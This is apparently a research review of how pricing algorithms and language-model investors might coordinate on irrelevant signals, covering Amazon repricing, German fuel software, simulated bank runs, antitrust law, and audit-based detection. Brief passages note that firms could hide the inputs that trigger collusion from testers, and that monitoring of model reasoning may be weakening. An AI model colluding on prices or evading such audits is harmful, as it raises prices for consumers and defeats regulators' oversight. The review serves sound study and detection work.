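On 26 and 27 May 1994, newspapers reported findings that NASDAQ dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that on 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began quoting odd eighths much more often, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. The same happened to Apple on the next trading day. The dealers changed their quotes together after a public event, but the event probably affected their payoffs, since publicity made an investigation more likely.

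Economists disagree about whether the dealers colluded. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argues that Christie and Schultz underrated preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who promises to match the best available price. A dealer who narrows the spread then wins few extra orders, so wide spreads can persist without collusion. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) suggest instead that when a dealer narrowed the spread, other dealers punished them with harassment or a refusal to trade. They could identify the dealer because quotes carried the dealer's name. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb predicted that dealers would use odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, and their data supported this.

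### Resetting prices on Amazon

Many Amazon sellers leave pricing to software that reacts to rivals within minutes. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that such software lowers prices at first. Firms that started using it cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. The usual rule is to charge slightly less than the cheapest rival, down to a minimum that the seller sets. Two sellers who both use this rule soon push each other down to the minimum.

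To avoid this, the companies that make the software developed an option called resetting. Suppose A and B each undercut the other by a cent, and A has set a minimum of $15 and a maximum of $20. When undercutting B would take A below $15, A's program raises its price back to $20. B's program, still undercutting by a cent, raises its price to $19.99, and the decline starts again. B hasn't agreed to anything and doesn't need the resetting option. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted resetting. These price cycles were still fairly rare in the data.

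The clock can serve as a signal because sellers can schedule their price resets. Among Amazon price cycles that lasted about a day, nearly all resets happened between 1 am and 9 am Chicago time, mostly within one hour around 4 am. If each seller chose that hour because it expected the others to, the hour would be a shared signal, like Thursday in Perth.

But a seller also has reason to reset its price to a higher level at 4 am without coordinating with anyone. Few people are shopping then, so it loses little if its rivals don't follow. One software company recommended night-time resets for this reason, and added that they often helped to raise prices "across all competition". Sellers' resets are closer together in time than they would need to be just to fall in quiet hours, though a default setting in the software could explain that.

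Musolff could check whether rivals were responding to the resets themselves, because the software company's computers were sometimes too busy to carry out every reset that sellers had scheduled. Competitors charged about 1.2% more when a reset went ahead than when it didn't. If they had been following only the clock, a missed reset would have made no difference, so they were reacting at least partly to the price, as undercutting programs are designed to do.

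The clock could still play a smaller role among sellers who all use resets. A software company could test this by moving some sellers' resets to a random hour and checking whether their rivals' resets moved too or stayed at 4 am.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a better algorithm than its rivals can raise prices in a whole market without coordination. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that algorithms that set both prices and advertising budgets can coordinate on prices below the competitive level when customers find it hard to compare offers. Sellers who spend less on advertising have lower costs to recover.

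### Petrol software in Germany

Self-learning pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that used it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how they set prices. They looked at how often each station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these four patterns changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title.

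Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. To reduce this problem, the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of encouragement from head office. They estimated that the software raised a station's margin by about 15% on average, but had no such effect on stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted it, and didn't rise if only some did. An earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) estimated a 28% rise for markets with two stations, or 2.2 cents a litre. On that basis, 40% would be about 3 cents.

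In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. If the programs had just been better at predicting demand, profits would probably have risen sooner. Clark and Ershov also report that the stations became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment that Q-learning programs develop in simulations.

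None of this is evidence of an irrelevant signal, but the researchers weren't looking for one. The programs do share some inputs, such as rain. Rain is a fundamental because it affects how many people drive, but two programs could still come to raise prices in the rain by more than demand justifies, because each has adapted to the other doing so. Assad and colleagues used the weather only to identify which stations had the software. Their data could also be used to test whether prices respond more strongly to rain in towns where all the stations use the software than in towns where only one does.

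German fuel stations now also have a common time for raising prices, set by the government. Since April 2026 they may raise prices only once a day, at noon, although Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* says the Federal Cartel Office has recorded many deviations. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the government's first evaluation found that fuel had probably not become cheaper, though prices were steadier over the day. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the upper house of parliament was discussing the rule by September.

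Fuel prices depend on much else, so this doesn't tell us whether the rule made coordination easier. It could have, because the law gave German stations a time for increases, whereas Perth's retailers took three years to settle on one without a leader. But German stations can still cut their prices at any time after noon.

### Why following a signal is usually legal

American and European law both distinguish high prices that firms agree on from high prices that they reach independently. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without an actual agreement. The moon scheme would be illegal under either law. Using software to carry out an agreement is also illegal. Fisher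 (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, gives the example of *United States v. Topkins*, in which a man who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to using computer code to fix prices with competitors.

Similar prices are usually lawful if firms have not agreed on anything. One reason is that firms have to watch and respond to each other to compete, so a court could hardly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road. Another is that collusion is hard to prove. Clark and Ershov point out that it is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price, and that when people coordinate, the rule they follow exists only in their heads. Courts have therefore concentrated on communication. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the European Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

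Suppose two sellers' programs have each learned, without any contact, to charge more when a public signal turns green. Customers might pay as much as they would under a secret agreement, even though the sellers have agreed to nothing. The sellers can also offer the innocent explanation that each program was doing what had earned the most. Clark and Ershov write that adopting pricing software without consulting competitors is lawful in most jurisdictions. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that this area of law might need to change if evidence of harm emerged. One of its ideas was to make firms that had broken competition law prove that their algorithms had not contributed.

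### When a shared signal or shared program could count

American courts also consider "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement more likely than independent action. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) identify a possible new plus factor, which is a firm choosing a worse pricing model because that model makes the same mistakes as a rival's.

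The following example uses their model. Half of customers will pay 4 for a product and half will pay only 1. Two sellers with no costs each use a program to guess which type a customer is, and charge 4 or 1 accordingly. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, or pick one at random if the prices are equal.

| Seller A's program | Seller B's program | A's average profit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, with the same mistakes as B's | Right 80% of the time | 1.05 |
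| Right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes | Right 80% of the time | 1.035 |

Seller A earns more with the less accurate program, because B never undercuts it. If both programs are right 80% of the time, a customer willing to pay 4 has a 36% chance of getting the low price from at least one seller when the programs' mistakes are unrelated, but only a 20% chance when they are identical. The shared mistakes carry no information about the customer, so they act much like an extrinsic signal. Two firms that both picked the best available program for ordinary reasons would probably be safe. A firm would find its choice harder to defend if it knowingly gave up accuracy to match its rival or, Jo and colleagues suggest, if it announced its choice of model as an invitation to others.

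Competitors can also coordinate through a shared supplier, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent agencies a message that the system would cap their discounts at 3%. The European Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless, for example, they had publicly distanced themselves from it. If a software company told all its clients that its program raised prices in response to a green light, clients who kept using the program could face a similar presumption.

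Recent American measures deal mostly with shared data. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes how the US Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of helping landlords share sensitive information and align their rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use competitors' confidential data to set rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses data from several owners.

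California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy and coercing anyone into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. But the definition covers only methods that use competitors' data, so a shared program that set two shops' prices purely by the clock would seem to fall outside it. California's older law would still apply if the shops had agreed to use the program to keep prices high.

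## Could AI investors start a run because of an irrelevant signal?

In theory they could, but nobody seems to have shown it in an experiment. AI investors have caused plenty of runs in simulations, but they were reacting to the state of the bank or fund, to bad luck in earlier rounds, or to their own guesses about one another.

### Why a sound bank can suffer a panic

As Ann and Ben's bank showed, the belief that others will withdraw can be reason enough to withdraw, which makes runs the classic setting for sunspots. In Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model, a sensible bank exposes itself to runs in order to insure depositors against needing their money early. Suppose 100 people each deposit a dollar, and 25 of them will need their money after one year, but nobody knows which 25. The bank's investments are worth only what they cost after one year but double after two. The bank promises $1.20 to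 anyone who withdraws after a year. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells $30 of investments to pay them. The other $70 grows to $140, which gives each of the remaining 75 people about $1.87.

If those 75 also withdraw early, the bank runs out of money after paying 83 people. Someone who tries to withdraw then has an 83% chance of getting $1.20, and someone who waits gets nothing. Waiting pays better than withdrawing only if no more than 66 people withdraw. Anything that leads patient depositors to expect more withdrawals than that, even a coin toss, can start a run. This argument does not assume that the depositors are human.

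### A fund with thirty AI investors

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied a similar problem in a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can redeem their shares early, which means cashing them in for 1 each. The fund must sell 1.25 of assets to raise each 1, because it sells in a hurry. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays gets

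2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the fundamentals. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody redeems, exactly 1 when 20 others do, and 0.79 when all 29 of the other active investors do. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both equilibria. The same is true for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range redeeming is always best, and above it staying is always best.

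Anand and colleagues varied two features of this game. In some treatments, they added default risk, so that the fund's investments returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This doesn't change the average payoff, so it shouldn't affect investors who care only about averages. In other treatments, each investor saw a slightly inaccurate private reading of θ instead of the true value.

| Treatment | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
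|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default risk | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | All redeem below 0.5, all stay above 0.77, and they split in between |
| θ known, default risk | Most redeem until θ reaches about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default risk |
| Private readings within 0.05 of θ, no default risk | More redeem than theory predicts | They switch near 0.57, as theory predicts |

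The Q-learners trained for 500,000 rounds. Without default risk, they coordinated perfectly, and every training run produced the same threshold. At that threshold, redeeming and staying pay the same on average if the other investors choose at random. Between 0.5 and 0.56, they all redeemed although they would all have earned more by staying.

Default risk made this much worse because of what psychologists call the hot stove effect, as when a cat that burns itself once avoids cold stoves too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a program estimates that staying pays 1.6. Each default lowers the estimate by a tenth, so five in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The program then redeems, and it learns more about staying only when it experiments, which it does less and less often. Each investor who redeems also makes staying less attractive to the rest, and if all the others redeem,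 staying pays only about 1.05 on average. A later summary by the same researchers, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), contrasts this "lose-lose" outcome with collusion between sellers, who gain from coordinating.

The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1. They all received the same prompt, with sampling randomness switched off, and each made a single decision. They correctly calculated how many others would have to redeem before staying was no longer worthwhile, but they disagreed about what the others would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose the better outcome. Others redeemed because they expected everyone to choose the safe option, or thought each investor was equally likely to stay or redeem. Tiny numerical differences between the calls to the model were enough to make identical copies reason differently.

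Private readings of θ made the copies' beliefs more alike. Each copy now expected the others to redeem if their readings fell below some threshold, as in a global game. Copies whose readings fell on different sides of that threshold still chose differently.

None of these treatments contained an extrinsic signal. The closest was a rewritten prompt that replaced the fund with an abstract choice between "Action A" and "Action B". The payoffs were the same, but fewer copies chose the action equivalent to redeeming, and more expected the others to stay. The wording may have changed what the copies expected of one another, but Anand and colleagues suspect instead that financial language makes the model more cautious. The wording also stayed the same from round to round, whereas a sunspot would vary.

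Each Q-learner keeps separate estimates for different values of θ and considers only the current round's payoff. This suggests that if it also saw a coin flip, it would keep one set of estimates for heads and another for tails, and the two would develop like separate training runs. Without default risk, all runs ended at the same threshold, so the coin should make no difference. With default risk, the share of investors redeeming varied considerably between runs at some middle values of θ. At those values, the same investors might learn by chance to redeem after heads and stay after tails, at least for a while.

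The language models seem more likely to follow a public signal. They disagreed in the range where both outcomes are equilibria, and people in Arifovic and Jiang's bank-run experiment responded most to random forecasts when they couldn't tell what others would do.

### Fifteen depositors and a shrinking bank

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) studied newer models in a bank run that could unfold over 12 rounds. Fifteen depositors had about 1 unit each in a bank. Withdrawing paid 1 per unit, and waiting until the end paid 1.114 if the bank survived. The bank had 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which would return 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if sold early. By these figures, depositors could withdraw about 8.5 of the 15 units before the bank became unable to pay the remaining depositors what it had promised.

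The researchers tested seven models in five trials each, using the same model for every depositor in a trial. The bank failed in 77% of trials. It failed every time with four of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but survived every time with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The design may have encouraged failure. Depositors reported a probability of withdrawing in each round, and the software used it to draw their actions. Over 12 rounds, even a steady 7% would usually be enough to make this bank fail. The prompt also reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals might signal danger. But the average reported probability rose towards 53%, which is much more than a small hedge. When depositors could form a coalition and lock in their deposits, the failure rate dropped to 26%, so a bank with these investments could often have survived.

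These depositors had no irrelevant signal to follow either. They saw their own balance, the bank's cash and assets, and the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round. That share is informative because withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at a loss. Fu and colleagues also didn't tell them the round number, which they might otherwise have used to coordinate.

### Does calling a run a sunspot explain it?

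Some researchers think social contagion explains runs better than sunspots do. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated depositors who could read one another's posts. A language model decided whether each depositor would withdraw, and could write a post for that depositor's contacts. Rajan and Ruaño based the network on Twitter activity in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. More connections between a bank's depositors made runs faster and more likely, even with the same fundamentals. The risk of failure rose sharply once information spread easily enough from one bank's depositors to another's.

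Rajan and Ruaño object that a sunspot is by definition unexpected and unrelated to fundamentals, so the theory can't predict when a run will start or which bank it will hit. Supervisors can't measure a sunspot or include one in a stress test. They can only rule out runs altogether, for example by insuring every deposit or suspending withdrawals. Rajan and Ruaño argue that economists end up using the idea as a label after a crisis, and that it leaves out how withdrawals spread between depositors, including through social ties, which can be measured.

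A defender of sunspots could first correct the definition by noting that a sunspot must be extrinsic (unrelated to fundamentals) but doesn't have to be unexpected. In Cass and Shell's model, people know how likely each state is.

In the theory, waiting is worthwhile only if enough depositors wait, and supervisors could also estimate the required share from a bank's balance sheet and its promises to depositors. In Arifovic and Jiang's experiment, random forecasts had a large effect only when that share was neither very low nor very high. AI depositors might respond to forecasts over a different range than people do.

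Social ties and sunspots are compatible explanations for a run, because a network can spread a meaningless rumour as easily as news of real withdrawals. A denser network could also make two depositors more likely to have seen the same rumour, and so help a sunspot start a run.

The objection still applies to sunspots as an explanation of particular crises. The theory doesn't predict which rumour depositors will act on. According to payments data that Rajan and Ruaño cite, a few large depositors drove the runs of March 2023, and the affected banks tended to have weak balance sheets. That looks more like a response to real information, which social media then amplified.

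### Do language models follow the crowd?

A run could also start if AI investors copied one another too readily. The Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested for such copying by repeating an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and can then buy, sell or do nothing. A trader follows the crowd by ignoring the private signal and doing what most earlier traders did.

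Four language models followed their own signals, buying on good ones and selling on bad ones, in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a version where prices moved more slowly, the figures were 97% and 51%.

The models even ignored the crowd when it was probably right. In another version, the price stayed at 50. If two more traders have bought than sold, the asset is worth 70 on average even to a trader with a bad signal, who should therefore buy. The models nearly always sold. Hansen and Lee got them to follow the crowd more often by telling them when it would be profitable, but the models still missed many opportunities.

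This is only weak evidence that AI investors would stay calm in a run. In the trading game, other people's trades are evidence about the asset but don't change what it is worth. Withdrawals from a bank reduce what is left for everyone else, so a model that ignores the crowd when trading may still have good reason to follow it in a bank run. The models in the trading game were also fairly old, and newer models in Fu and colleagues' bank game withdrew in large numbers.

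Hansen and Lee's test of colours is more relevant to sunspots. Using green for good news and red for bad, instead of the original white and blue, made little difference. But when red meant good news and green meant bad, the models traded in exactly the wrong direction in about a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largely unaffected. Some models' colour associations were therefore strong enough to override their instructions. AI depositors might agree on what a randomly chosen red light meant without any practice.

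### AI traders who hold back together

Traders can also coordinate without a panic. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that had private information about an asset and learned by trial and error. Trading heavily on such information moves the price and reveals some of it, so the speculators all earn more if they all hold back. They learned to hold back without any agreement or communication, and the market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

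They sustained this partly by reacting to prices. In a typical price-trigger strategy, traders hold back while the price stays within a normal range and trade aggressively if it moves too far, because a large move suggests that someone has cheated. Random orders from outsiders can set off the same response when nobody has cheated. This resembles a sunspot, because a random event changes what all the traders do partly through their expectations of one another. But the price isn't an extrinsic signal, because it affects profits directly and is evidence of what rivals did.

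When random trading is heavy, the programs hold back for a different reason, which Goldstein (2026) calls "artificial stupidity". Bad luck leads them to discard aggressive strategies that would have been profitable, much as defaults discouraged Anand and colleagues' investors from staying.

More sophisticated programs might do more damage. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, also by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, considers speculators who plan ahead in a market where some investors buy whenever prices rise. The speculators buy together, which pushes up the price and attracts these trend-followers. They then sell together at a profit, and the bubble ends in a sudden fall. The speculators' own trades drive the price, so no sunspot is involved. They could in principle use a public signal to decide when to start selling, but each would be tempted to sell just before the others.

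### Can an irrelevant cue cause a run?

The best evidence that an irrelevant cue can move AI investors comes from models making decisions alone. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), language models chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. Before each choice, they looked at an unrelated picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described what it brought to mind. Positive pictures made them 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the stock than negative pictures did, although their estimates of the chance that the stock would gain barely changed. The effect was weaker in more advanced models.

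Zheng points out that such biases may cancel out if investors see different things, but not if they all use the same app and see the same thing. Even then, the investors would be sharing a bias rather than coordinating.

In a fund, though, a shared bias could set off coordination. Suppose θ is 0.6 in Anand and colleagues' game, and each of the other 29 active investors redeems with probability 60%. Staying pays about 1.04 on average, which is more than redeeming pays. If a gloomy picture raised that probability to 77%, staying would pay about 0.95. An investor that was unaffected by pictures but knew what the others had seen should then redeem too. For investors who reasoned this way, the picture would work much like a sunspot. No experiment has yet shown that a picture would affect redemptions this much.

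Anand and colleagues' game could test for such a run with one addition. The experimenter would show all 30 investors a forecast that most will redeem or that most will stay, tell them that a computer picked it at random, and compare their choices at three values of θ. At 0.6, following the forecast makes sense if the others follow it. At 0.45, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and at 0.8, staying is. Investors who followed the forecast at all three values would probably just be obeying it, but those who followed it only at 0.6 would be using it to predict one another, and could start a run over a forecast they all knew was random.

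## How could an outsider detect such coordination, and what would prevent it?

Suppose an investigator has the complete records of one seller's pricing program and finds that it charges more in even minutes than in odd ones. The records don't show why. If the program does this because a rival's program does the same, the investigator can discover that only by examining both programs together. Even then, the pattern could have an innocent cause, such as a cost that both sellers know about and the investigator doesn't.

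### Why one agent's records are not enough

An outsider who checks each agent's records separately can miss coordination between them. Suppose two bidders in an auction each make offers that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller receives the higher offer. If the offers are unrelated, the seller receives 2/3 on average. If the bidders always make the same offer, the average falls to 1/2. The seller loses a quarter of its income, although the distribution of each bidder's offers is unchanged.

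*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test based on one bidder's history can detect such a link if the shared random element is new in every round and the investigator can't see it. Any such test would flag linked bidders exactly as often as unconnected ones, however much data the investigator collected. A signal that helps predict its own next value is easier to detect, because it leaves a pattern in each bidder's own offers. The "busy" and "slack" signs in Azariadis's economy were signals of this kind.

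Coordination is hard to detect by comparing bidders with one another, because honest bidders' bids can also be closely correlated. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions in which companies bid to assemble the next batch of transactions on Ethereum, a blockchain. They first removed the part of each bid that public information could explain. What remained was still so correlated between apparently innocent pairs that a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on which pairs they excluded. More data didn't lower the threshold, because these correlations were real. Some arose because one operator lawfully bid under several names.

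In a separate experiment with 20 language models, two agents running the same model under different instructions had a correlation of about 0.05, and agents running different models had almost none. A screen set for the Ethereum auctions would miss a correlation that weak, although the two settings may not be comparable. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to identify conspiracies. On one day, grouping 40 bidding names into 23 operators raised a standard measure of market concentration from 0.07 to 0.23.

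### Too many signals and too many hidden causes

An investigator who has both agents' records still has to guess which of countless possible signals they follow. If the investigator tests 1,000 irrelevant signals at the usual 5% level, about 50 will seem to matter by chance. Searching half of the records and checking any apparent link against the other half removes most of these false alarms, but it can't find a signal that nobody recorded.

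Another kind of test works even if the investigator doesn't know the signal. If agents always play the same equilibrium and their private information is unrelated, their choices should be unrelated once the investigator accounts for the known fundamentals. If they switch between equilibria, their choices will usually stay correlated. A hidden cost or demand shock also makes choices correlated. To distinguish these two causes, *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types* (de Paula and Tang, 2020) proposes comparing agents from different but similar games.

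Suppose two towns each have petrol stations A and B, and the investigator compares A in the first town with B in the second. Roadworks that affect only one town can't make these two stations' choices correlated. But if both towns follow the same signal, they will tend to switch equilibria together, and the choices will still be correlated. In de Paula and Tang's numerical examples, two players each made a yes-or-no choice and preferred not to match. The covariance between choices in paired games went from about −0.03 when the rarer equilibrium occurred 10% of the time to about −0.08 when both were equally common. The covariance between two yes-or-no choices always lies between −0.25 and 0.25.

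The method fails if a hidden shock, such as a change in wholesale prices, reaches both towns. It also shows only that there is more than one equilibrium, not what selects between them. In De Paula and Tang's example of married couples deciding when to retire, the selection might come from regional custom. Fitting a correlated equilibrium to the data doesn't identify the cause either. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) does this for simulated traffic, but its method assumes that a device coordinates the drivers, so a good fit doesn't prove that one exists.

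### Testing a copy of the system

An investigator who can run copies of both agents can use the randomised-signal test from the first section. In the earlier game, two sellers earn 3 each if both price high, 2 each if both price low and nothing if their prices differ. If the investigator suspects that the sellers follow the last digit of a share index, they can keep costs and demand fixed and show both copies an even digit in ten rounds and an odd digit in ten others, in random order.

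| Digit shown to both | Both price high | Both price low |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 9 rounds | 1 round |
| Odd | 1 round | 9 rounds |

If the digit had no effect, the sellers would have priced high in the same ten rounds whatever digits they saw. Of the 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the 20 rounds get even digits, only 202 give a split at least this uneven in either direction, so chance would produce such a split about once in 900 experiments. A hidden cost shock can't explain the result, because the investigator chose the order at random. The same split would be much weaker evidence if the investigator had found it by searching old records, because among 1,000 irrelevant signals, about one would look this convincing by luck.

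The investigator must still determine whether the digit matters because it helps predict the other seller's price. The investigator can test this by replacing seller B with a newcomer that knows the costs and demand but has never met A. If A prices high on even digits and low on odd ones, a newcomer that always prices high averages 1.5, whereas B averaged 2.5. The investigator then tells the newcomer A's rule. If its average rises to 2.5, the newcomer had done worse than B because it didn't know how to predict A's price from the digit. Such gaps can be large, as they were for the conventionally trained neural networks in the cooking game.

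Another check is to let A keep learning alongside a newcomer that ignores the digit. If A gradually stops following the digit, its habit depended on its partner following the digit too.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains why regulators shouldn't rely on simulated tests alone. Pricing programs take so many inputs that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and real market conditions may differ from those in the test. A firm could also hide the inputs that trigger collusion, much as Volkswagen concealed its cars' true emissions from regulators. Reading a language model's written reasoning might reveal which signal it follows, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

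### Auditing for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing the prices a seller's program charges in the real market, without inspecting its code. The auditor calculates the seller's regret, which here means how much more the seller would have earned by replacing every instance of each price with a better one, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. A seller counts as non-colluding if its regret shrinks towards zero over time.

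1. In every round, the program records the probability it gave to each price, the price it actually charged and how much it sold.
2. The auditor estimates what the other prices would have sold. To make up for prices that the program rarely tries, a sale at a price with a 10% probability counts ten times.
3. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most in those rounds, and adds up the gains.
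4. The auditor repeats this for every cost the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest total.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the result is below a set limit.

Suppose first that undercutting wins all the customers, and two sellers keep prices high by threatening to retaliate. Each earns 3 a day but would have earned 4 by pricing low while its rival priced high. That difference of 1 a day is its regret, so it fails the test. Hartline and colleagues deliberately leave out the retaliation that would have followed, because they regard prices that depend on such threats as collusive.

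The two sellers that follow the digit would pass the audit. Whatever the digit, either seller would have earned nothing by charging the other price, so neither has any regret. This is true of every agent in a correlated equilibrium, and Hartline and colleagues define non-collusion as one seller's side of such an equilibrium. They allow correlated prices because sellers often respond to the same real information. Hotels in a business district, for example, all know that demand is higher during the week. The audit can't distinguish this from following a meaningless digit, since in both cases each seller is charging its most profitable price.

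This blind spot matters most in markets where more than one outcome is self-consistent in a single round. Where undercutting wins customers, a signal can keep prices high only with the help of a threat or a mistake, and either would leave regret. The audit would also catch the earlier scheme in which two sellers charged a randomly drawn price. A weaker audit that compared a seller's profit only with what a single fixed price would have earned would miss it. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) give another reason to prefer the stricter audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, where they show that a seller can manipulate many programs that pass only the weaker one into charging high prices, and that both sellers gain.

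### Later versions and their limits

The original audit required a seller's program to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round, so a seller that refused to charge $13 would fail however hard it competed. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For prices the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the sales that would make the seller's regret highest without contradicting the data, and the seller passes if its regret is still low.

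Uncertainty about sellers' costs remains a problem. In the 2025 paper's simulations, Q-learning sellers with high prices passed the audit when the auditor allowed for costs well above the true ones. In the standard two-seller market, the monopoly price of about 1.92 would be the competitive price if each product cost about 1.53 to make instead of 1. An auditor who can't rule out a cost of 1.53 would therefore have to pass two sellers that were colluding perfectly. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating what the seller's costs could reasonably be.

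The audit may also need a lot of data. Suppose a seller chooses between two prices and gives each at least a 10% chance. By the formula in the 2024 paper, about 2 million rounds are enough to estimate its regret to within 5% of the highest price, with 95% confidence. With 15 prices, each with at least a 1% chance, the figure is about 17 billion. These numbers of rounds are enough even in the worst case, so a practical audit might need far fewer.

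An auditor can also judge only what happened. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program, and the coin picks the competitive one, the seller passes the audit. Two programs that would coordinate on a rare signal would also pass if the signal hadn't yet appeared.

Xu and colleagues raise a different objection. Their linked bidders could earn more by changing their bids, so they have some regret and aren't in a correlated equilibrium. But the honest bidders in their simulations, whose bids varied for no good reason, had at least as much regret. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the linked ones.

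A stricter rule could catch the sellers that follow the digit. It would require a seller to have no regret and also to earn no more than the best fixed price would have earned. Each of these sellers averages 2.5, while the best fixed price against the same rival would have earned 1.5. The digit therefore gives each seller valuable information about its rival, though none about costs or demand.

But *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that a broad class of learning programs can't always meet both requirements. Its example has three actions whose payoffs change halfway through.

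| Action | Payoff per round, first half | Payoff per round, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

No fixed action averages more than zero. A program that reliably avoids regret has to choose action 1 throughout the first half and action 2 for at least half of the second, so it averages at least 0.25 by adapting. Hartline and colleagues conclude that a ban on all implicit exchange of information between algorithms would also rule out programs that compete properly. They acknowledge that their worst-case games may not be typical, so the proof is a better argument against a blanket ban than against narrower rules.

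### What would prevent it

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce coordination among agents, but none of the tests involved AI agents in a harmful sunspot equilibrium. Each method could also prevent coordination that people want.

| Remedy | Where researchers have tested it | Useful coordination it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the common input | Fishing simulations, language models with shared identifiers | Taking turns at fishing or on a radio channel |
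| Stagger the agents' timing | Q-learning sellers | Rotas in which everyone must act in the same round |
| Make each agent's randomness independent | Language-model bidders, simple learning programs | Matching choices among agents that share no other cue |
| Use different models | Language-model sellers and bidders | Understanding a partner's signals without practice |
| Use learners that avoid dominated actions (those that always earn less than some alternative) | Simulated sellers, with a supporting proof | Restraint that pays off only later |

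**Removing the common input** worked well when agents needed to act independently. Ezaki's language models divided a task properly once each had its own identifier instead of a shared one. In the simulated fishery, however, some fleets wiped out the fish early when they had no signal, but not when they had one. Some inputs are also too useful to remove, such as the day of the week for a hotel.

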